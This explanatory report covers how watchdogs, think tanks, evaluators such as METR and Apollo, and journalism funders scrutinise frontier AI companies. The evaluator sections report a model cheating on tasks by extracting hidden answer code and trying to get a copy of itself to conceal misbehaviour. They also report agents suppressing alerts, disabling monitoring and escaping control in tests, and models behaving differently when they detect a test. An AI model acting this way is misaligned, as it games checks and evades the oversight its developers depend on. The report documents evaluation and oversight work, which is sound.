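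Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took weeks to publish its model card, a short counterpart to a system card. Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned whether the delay broke Google's public commitments. Google said the first release had been experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and did not need one. OpenAI did not publish one later, and no law at the time required it to.

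Companies can also change their commitments, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an academic rating, found that some had apparently weakened without clear justification. Companies often gave no log of what they had changed or why, so outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. The frameworks also scored poorly, with medians between 16 and 21 percent in the four areas assessed.

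Tyler Johnston's Midas Project has challenged OpenAI more often than most groups have. In June 2025 it and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*, an online archive of concerns about the company's governance, leadership and culture, drawn from public filings, news reports and statements by former staff. The archive describes how OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, later arranged for the cap to rise by 20 percent a year, and then planned to abolish it. Few of the facts were new, but the archive put years of changes in one place.

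The archive appeared during a fight over OpenAI's plan to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. That April, more than 50 organisations had asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to intervene, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). They doubted the plan would protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit and "not selling it".

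In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it had talked to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The petition may have helped. *The OpenAI Files* came out a month later, so it could not have caused that decision, but the final terms remained open until October.

SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, so a broken promise tracked by a watchdog can now be a violation of the law. The Midas Project alleged such a violation in February 2026, just over a month after the law took effect, over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was OpenAI's first to reach the "high" cybersecurity level of its Preparedness Framework. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and it saw no sign that OpenAI had put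 them in place.

Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's defence in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it needed the safeguards only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over extended periods. It said this model lacked such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it published with the model.

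That defence has two weaknesses. OpenAI issued the clarification alongside the release it was meant to excuse, and the company admitted that it had no definitive test of autonomy and relied on substitutes. Encode's Nathan Calvin thought the original wording was unambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The group's second accusation, in September, required less interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI committed to giving every new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra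 contained no tiers.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices met particular legal requirements. The older framework covers part of the gap because it deals with cybersecurity, but according to the Midas Project it includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the July attack had just made prominent. If that is correct, OpenAI had promised an assessment that none of its published documents contained.

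Two months later, on 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI on different grounds, over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the legal basis as the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, and the press accounts don't mention the Midas Project's accusations. Bonta's office had been building its own AI expertise since at least February, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), so it may well have developed its case independently.

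The lawsuit also shows how much a group can miss by reading only public documents. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of those cases public. If so, someone who read everything OpenAI published would have known of about a third of them. Investigators with a subpoena learned of the rest, and Bonta's office still complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

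Published material still helped the state, as Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesman objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and he listed the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. He has a point about incentives, because a developer can limit the evidence available to prosecutors by publishing less.

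The Midas Project got a quicker result from investigating political spending. In spring 2026 Johnston found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Build American AI is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Leading the Future said it had not known about the platform and no longer used the vendor responsible, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*.

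### Analysing policy for officials

Policy analysts usually study a rule or a technology rather than one company's behaviour. They write for the officials who will decide on policy, and often mention a company only as an example.

The RAND Corporation, a large research institute that does much of its work for the American government, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The report lists 38 ways to attack weights and defines five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Google DeepMind adopted these levels in its safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited it for doing so. This is a rare case in which outsiders can see a company using a think tank's work.

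The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studies AI and national security. It collects data on research, investment and talent, and translates Chinese documents. It seldom judges a particular company, but *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, contrasted Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which they thought had pushed competitors to cut corners. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman complained to her about the paper a few weeks before she and other directors fired him. Her board seat gave her unusual knowledge of the company but made it harder to criticise it freely.

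The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, studies how governments and companies should manage advanced models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by GovAI researcher Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement powers. Later laws contain versions of these ideas. The co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who understood the technology well but were also helping to design rules for their own employers.

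The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a smaller think tank in Washington, has concentrated on practical questions such as how to keep restricted chips from buyers who aren't allowed to have them. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, describes how a chip could exchange timed signals with a trusted server. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The Chip Security Act, a Senate bill from May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported chips. Other think tanks had promoted similar ideas, so the institute should not get sole credit for the proposal.

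The AI Now Institute in New York gives the most attention to named companies because it regards their power as the main problem. *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that a few firms use their control of data, computing and money to set the terms on which everyone else lives with AI. The institute's leaders, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, had both advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI, so its views have reached regulators through them as well as through its reports.

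None of these five organisations routinely audits what a frontier company does. They can give officials a definition, a technical method or a draft rule, but officials still need someone else to check whether a company follows it.

### Scenarios, books and campaigns

A scenario describes what could follow if present trends continue, without adding new facts about any company. The best-known recent example reached people who would never read a system card.

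In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused OpenAI's exit terms, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI takes over more and more of its own research until it surpasses human experts. In one of the story's two endings, the race with China continues and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control. The story draws on trends in computing and AI performance, war games and comments from specialists.

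The scenario reached Washington through the press, probably helped by Kokotajlo's break with OpenAI. Kevin Roose wrote about it in the New York Times on the day it came out, and Ross Douthat of the same newspaper interviewed Kokotajlo in May. Later that month Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the paper. When Douthat asked about slowing down, Vance took the subject seriously but worried that China might not pause if America did.

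In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, with convincing Representative Greg Casar that AI could wipe out humanity. He also quotes Soares's account of a meeting with one representative in autumn 2026, where about six members turned up with urgent questions. Soares said he had previously struggled to get lawmakers' attention.

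Both men want Congress to worry about extinction, so they have a motive to see progress. Mowshowitz himself attributes the sudden demand for meetings to the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He thinks the book had prepared some lawmakers to react to these events. That seems plausible for Casar but explains little about the others who came.

Other campaigns target the people in charge. The Revolving Door Project, which watches ties between government and business, launched a database of what it calls AI villains. According to Common Dreams' *Who Are the Biggest AI Villains?*, it covers well-known executives such as Altman and Elon Musk, as well as Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's government affairs, and former employees of an investment firm who took posts in the Trump administration. A reporter could use the database to find connections worth checking, although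 its title shows that its compilers disapprove of the people in it.

The consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California sued OpenAI, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. They argued that the companies cannot adequately control what they build, and asked for a halt to further development. California's suit is much more limited, asking a judge to stop OpenAI's allegedly unlawful practices, take away any profits from them and impose penalties.

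## Outside evaluators and government testers

Outside evaluators can examine things that reporters and think tanks only hear about, such as an unreleased model or the records of a company's internal AI agents. They can do this only if the company gives them access, and it usually sets conditions.

The best-known evaluator is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. She wanted a neutral third party to develop tests of AI models, and thought she could argue for safety more effectively from outside a company.

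### How an evaluation works

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR first accepted a standard non-disclosure agreement, which limits what it can reveal. No common rules govern these agreements, though several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard from an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 sets minimum working conditions and asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

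OpenAI then gave METR the final version of the model, which matters because a test of an early version may not apply to the one customers use. It also supplied a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI answered a questionnaire and told METR about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company.

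Evaluators want to test a model with its safeguards off, to learn what it could do for someone who got around them, and with them on, to learn how well they work. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, found that the model without safeguards occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. SecureBio tested the safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of customers. With them on, the model refused 66 percent of high-risk prompts, while the best models on the same test refuse over 90 percent.

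Evaluators often have very little time. For OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio agreed to five business days, although AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power, since an evaluator that turns down a short test may not get to test the model at all.

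METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

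METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but besides the long-term trend in AI capabilities, METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had produced and shared.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it reported that it had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

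Some evaluators review a company's reasoning instead of testing its model. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of later evidence, and found the company's case inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR published this criticism, so an evaluator that works with a company can still criticize it publicly.

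### How well tests predict behaviour

More time would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize test results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said the difficulty grows when evaluators test several models acting together instead of one, because more things can affect the result.

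Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that companies were losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. A test that finds little misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehaviour. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

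Evaluators see some value in their work. Mallen said there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not cheating on tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, said evaluations are among the industry's best evidence about safety.

Evaluators also test whether a company would notice misbehaviour by its AI agents. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. According to METR, employees of METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI and reported similar success in October. The companies can fix weaknesses like these even if nobody can predict what the next model will do. But to find them, evaluators need access to internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.

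### METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute

Apollo Research studies whether models might secretly work against their developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models. The table compares them with METR. For the two nonprofits, METR and Apollo, it uses the most extensive recent arrangement each has had. METR's was at Anthropic and began in October 2026, and Apollo's was at OpenAI and began that November.

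| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with company hardware, office space and internal systems | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Models that companies agree to share |
| Payment | No fee, but free access and use of models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Public money |
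| Publication | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Publishes selected results |
| Legal power to demand access | None | None | None |

METR is independent in the sense that it takes no fee from the companies and chooses its own research methods. But it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, because they give it access to unreleased models and free computing power. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. These ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

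Apollo can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, but it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A worried employee's account could therefore influence Apollo's investigation without being made public.

The British institute depends on AI companies for access to models, though not for money. It is not a regulator, and the companies let government institutes test their models under voluntary commitments, as City AM noted in 2025. The institute therefore cannot require access or stop a company from withdrawing it. The Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. A suggested link to US government pressure was unconfirmed, so the episode is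 better evidence of the institute's weak position than of anyone's motives.

Government testers may also learn things they don't tell the public. In June 2026 the US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, to stop releasing public reports on its evaluations of advanced models. Miller (2026) reported in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that he cited national security. Outsiders could no longer compare the results with the companies' claims, though officials could still act on them.

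### The promise to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in outside evaluators and giving them access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that included a voluntary promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

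Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote other companies' use of Anthropic's AI tools. Neither firm's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest, according to NPR.

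Publication rights were harder to agree on. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The difficulty is real because a detail that helps an outsider judge a model's risks can also help a competitor copy the model.

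By 15 October Anthropic had partly accommodated the evaluators. It announced that six METR staff now had roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, apart from customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. It gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

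Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR was the only group in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio started in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture's partnership was also at an early stage, and its access was more limited than METR's.

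Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against the company, since large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave things unreviewed. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, whereas a bank cannot legally choose its regulator.

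OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo is to examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether models have tried this during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase does not cover other runs. The other two organisations are Transluce, a research nonprofit, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it works more like a contractor than an auditor.

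Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge because none gave evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled the White House accord and did not mention the September promise. It also called them a first phase, so broader access may follow. By the start of December, Anthropic had largely done what it promised with one evaluator, while OpenAI had started several more limited projects.

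### What readers lose to redactions

An assessment METR published on 5 November suggests how much even a well-placed evaluator may have to leave out. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

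METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what sped up Anthropic's AI R&D would help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

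That is a serious argument, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. This project began before the September pledge, under looser rules that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The terms announced in October are stricter on paper, but they will make a difference only if Anthropic interprets the permitted categories narrowly.

METR's access to the private version of an Anthropic report had already produced one finding that was not redacted. In August, Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.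 The public statement was not false, but people who had only the published version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

### When access is a legal right

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. Kokotajlo told NPR that changing the balance of power would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. American law has only begun to move in that direction. A company can comply with California's disclosure rule by reporting that no outside evaluators took part. The yearly audits in Illinois will go further, but their value will depend heavily on who selects the auditors and what the auditors may inspect.

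The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR. Article 92 gives the European Commission the legal power, which the British institute lacks, to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can use this power to check compliance when the company's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, and it can request access to the model, including its source code.

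The Commission is also paying for outside expertise. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it had joined a group of organisations that will spend three years helping the EU's AI Office monitor whether AI makes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats more accessible. A company that refuses the Commission access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, whereas refusing the British institute carries no legal penalty.

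## Who pays for the scrutiny

Many news organisations are short of money just when AI companies need close reporting. Two groups with a strong interest in how the public sees AI have offered to help. Wealthy donors who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe pay the salaries of some reporters who cover it. AI companies pay publishers for articles, give newsrooms software and, in one case, fund whole local newsrooms. Both kinds of support raise the same questions: who gives, how much, to whom, on what terms, and whether readers find out.

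### The Tarbell Center and its donors

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that pays reporters to cover AI inside established newsrooms. According to its *Fellowship*, applicants take a work test and an interview with the centre before any newsroom interviews them. Fellows spend three months on a full-time, mostly remote course in AI and journalism, then nine months reporting for a host such as TIME, CBS News or MIT Technology Review. They earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows with at least seven years' experience earn up to $135,000. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

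Nearly all of the centre's money comes from two sources. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in grants since 2022. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gave 89 percent of that. It distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The investor Jaan Tallinn gave another 8 percent, most recently $807,000 in September 2026 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, gave $150,000, or less than 1 percent.

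These donors are worried about AI, but Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic. A suspicious reader could therefore look for a slant against AI companies in general, and for one in favour of Anthropic, in the fellows' work. Max Tani, Semafor's media editor, found that some of the fellows' stories were positive about AI and that others criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic (Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*).

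In October 2026 the centre started to fund newsrooms directly on a much larger scale. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that its earlier reporting grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and came to about $400,000 over four years. The new grants will mostly be between $50,000 and $500,000. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the first two: $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team, which covers AI, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show that Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR. The centre particularly wants accountability reporting on frontier AI companies and investigations of lobbying, but its priorities also include China, jobs and AI's "transformative potential".

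The centre also publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says the publication is editorially independent of its funders. But its readers don't have the protection of a separate host newsroom like Bloomberg's, where a fellow answers to the host's editors.

Cillian Crosson, the centre's executive director, says one firewall keeps donors out of the centre's work and another keeps the centre out of the newsrooms it supports. If both hold, donors cannot order or stop a story. People at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that their own editors direct the fellows. Roose said the centre had not interfered in editorial decisions when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer.

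A firewall of this kind still leaves the centre free to choose whom it trains and which subjects it funds. In its appeal for donations on Manifund, the centre lists obstacles to good coverage of AI. Most are ordinary problems such as understaffed newsrooms, but one is scepticism among journalists that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years. The centre says it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI rather than on ideology. But because it regards this scepticism as an obstacle, it may rate a sceptical applicant's understanding lower. Donors could therefore get more reporters who take rapid progress seriously without asking for a particular article.

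The money also changes how much AI coverage there is. The Washington Examiner pointed out that NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. An editor who has to cut staff can keep a reporter on AI because someone else pays for the position, while other subjects lose their reporters.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

The fellowship became controversial after NBC News published a story in autumn 2025 on OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics. OpenAI complained privately to NBC and, as Tani reported, objected to the story's funding rather than its content. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the story included the Future of Life Institute, one of the centre's donors. NBC then added a disclosure of the connection without announcing the change.

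OpenAI had a point about disclosure. One of the company's critics helped to fund the organisation that paid the reporter, which was relevant to readers deciding how far to believe those critics. NBC could have disclosed this on the first day without weakening the story.

The link is a much weaker reason to doubt the reporting itself. The institute's contribution was a small part of the centre's income, and the San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas before NBC did. OpenAI's chief strategy officer also defended the subpoenas publicly, so nobody disputed that the company had sent them.

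Crosson told Tani that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and he found it telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. An executive at one of the centre's partner outlets thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

Tani credited the fellows with interesting work and newsworthy scoops. But with trust in the media at a record low, he thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an outside organisation with an ideological point of view. Semafor had itself taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. A specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

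That is a common problem in this field. Naina Bajekal, the Coefficient Giving communications director who defended the arrangement to Tani, used to be executive editor of TIME, which had taken four Tarbell fellows. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the outside evaluator Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to the centre in 2025. He wrote that its reporters had often read the research before they called him, and that their articles contained fewer errors than he was used to. His comparison is useful because he has dealt with other reporters too, but he made it while advising a donor to fund the centre.

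A similar accusation against TIME is unconfirmed and much weaker. In September 2026 the conservative site Townhall (2026) alleged that two writers of a cover story on AI risk had ties to the Tarbell Center and that the magazine had not told its readers. Townhall relied on a single social-media post for the claim about disclosure. It quoted no reply from TIME or the centre, and it did not establish whether the ties were current.

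### Fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service uses a similar model in government, paying for fellows who work on AI in public offices and think tanks. According to Tani, Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the institute, which had funded fellows who worked on AI in Democratic senators' offices. The Washington Examiner has reported that the institute's fellows sometimes work on policies that affect the goals of effective altruists.

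A senator's office gains expertise it might struggle to afford. It also gets advice on regulation from a fellow whose salary ultimately comes from a foundation with views on the subject. The funding's effect is harder to check here than in a newsroom, where a fellow's articles are public and anyone can look for errors, because advice to a senator usually stays private.

The industry has its own ways to reach lawmakers. OpenAI has hired senior Democrats to lobby in California and Republicans to lobby the federal government, Tani reported. People who meet a company lobbyist know whom the lobbyist represents, but a constituent or company dealing with a senator's office may not know who pays a Horizon fellow on the staff. A public list of fellows, their offices and their funders would solve most of this problem.

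### What AI companies pay for

OpenAI has given grants to news organizations and formed partnerships with them. The table draws on Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024), a Nieman Lab article on the Axios newsrooms, and OpenAI's September announcement (2026). The figures for Lenfest's second round come from Blake's *OpenAI Commits $10 Million to Lenfest AI Program* (2026). Credits are vouchers for the company's own products.

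| Recipient | What OpenAI gives | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project, 2023 | $5 million and $5 million in credits | Grants to nonprofit local newsrooms and a studio for AI tools |
| American Journalism Project, renewed July 2026 | $5 million and $3 million in credits over two years | More grants and shared tools |
| Lenfest Institute, 2024 | Part of a $10 million programme with Microsoft | AI projects at big-city news organisations |
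| Lenfest Institute, renewed September 2026 | $5 million and up to $5 million in credits | A second round, open to local TV stations as well |
| Axios, 2025 | An undisclosed sum over three years | Four new local newsrooms |
| Journalism schools at CUNY and Northwestern, 2026 | More than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions | Use by graduate students and faculty |

The commitments to the American Journalism Project and Lenfest add up to about $38 million, counting credits at face value and including Microsoft's share. That is more than the Tarbell Center has received from its donors, but OpenAI's grants mostly help newsrooms use AI for tasks such as translation, data analysis and fundraising. Many of the recipients are local outlets that may never investigate a frontier AI company. Tarbell's donors pay people to report on AI, so their money funds that coverage more directly.

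OpenAI's influence would probably come from publishers' dependence on its products. A publisher that builds its archive search or advertising sales on one company's software may find it awkward to fall out with that company. Credits also turn newsrooms into customers. Some recipients must share their findings with other news organisations, which was a condition of the $150,000 the San Francisco Standard received from the Lenfest programme, according to Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’*. The Standard is also a Tarbell partner, so it has ties to both sides.

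The journalism schools involve less money. Students will learn to use AI on ChatGPT, and OpenAI hopes to expand the programme. In 2023 the company also gave a grant to help launch a New York University initiative that studies journalism ethics, including AI in journalism. A researcher there who criticised OpenAI's dealings with the press would be criticising a funder.

The Axios deal goes further than the others because it pays for reporting staff. Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, had earlier complained about publishers "begging OpenAI and Google for money", though he added that he would happily take a cheque. He told Nieman Lab that the amount was "significant" but that nothing Axios did depended on OpenAI, and that Axios planned to keep the four newsrooms open if the funding stopped. Axios has continued to publish stories that OpenAI would not welcome, including a 2026 article on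 companies' retreat from safety pledges, but readers cannot know whether it has held back on other occasions.

### Licensing deals and lawsuits

Licensing deals can be worth far more than grants. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the deal between its parent company, News Corp, and OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's technology. Most publishers have not announced figures. Under these deals a chatbot may summarise the publisher's articles with attribution and a link.

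By May 2025 several dozen publishers had signed licensing agreements with OpenAI or revenue-sharing agreements with the search company Perplexity, according to the Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025). The Tow Center interviewed 34 people, most of them from news organisations. Some called the deals frightening for journalism, while others saw them as potentially free money. Many agreed that the deals at least established that AI companies should pay for news.

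These publishers already know that technology companies can withdraw support. Google promised $1 billion for news partnerships in 2020 and Facebook made a similar promise in 2021, while several governments were pressuring them. Facebook began to pull out in 2022. When California considered a law that would make platforms fund local journalism, Google threatened to remove links to the state's news sites and paused licensing arrangements with them, the Tow Center reports. Google was trying to influence a law, and the Tow Center gives no example of a company cutting off a publisher over a critical article. But a publisher that relies on the income has to consider the possibility.

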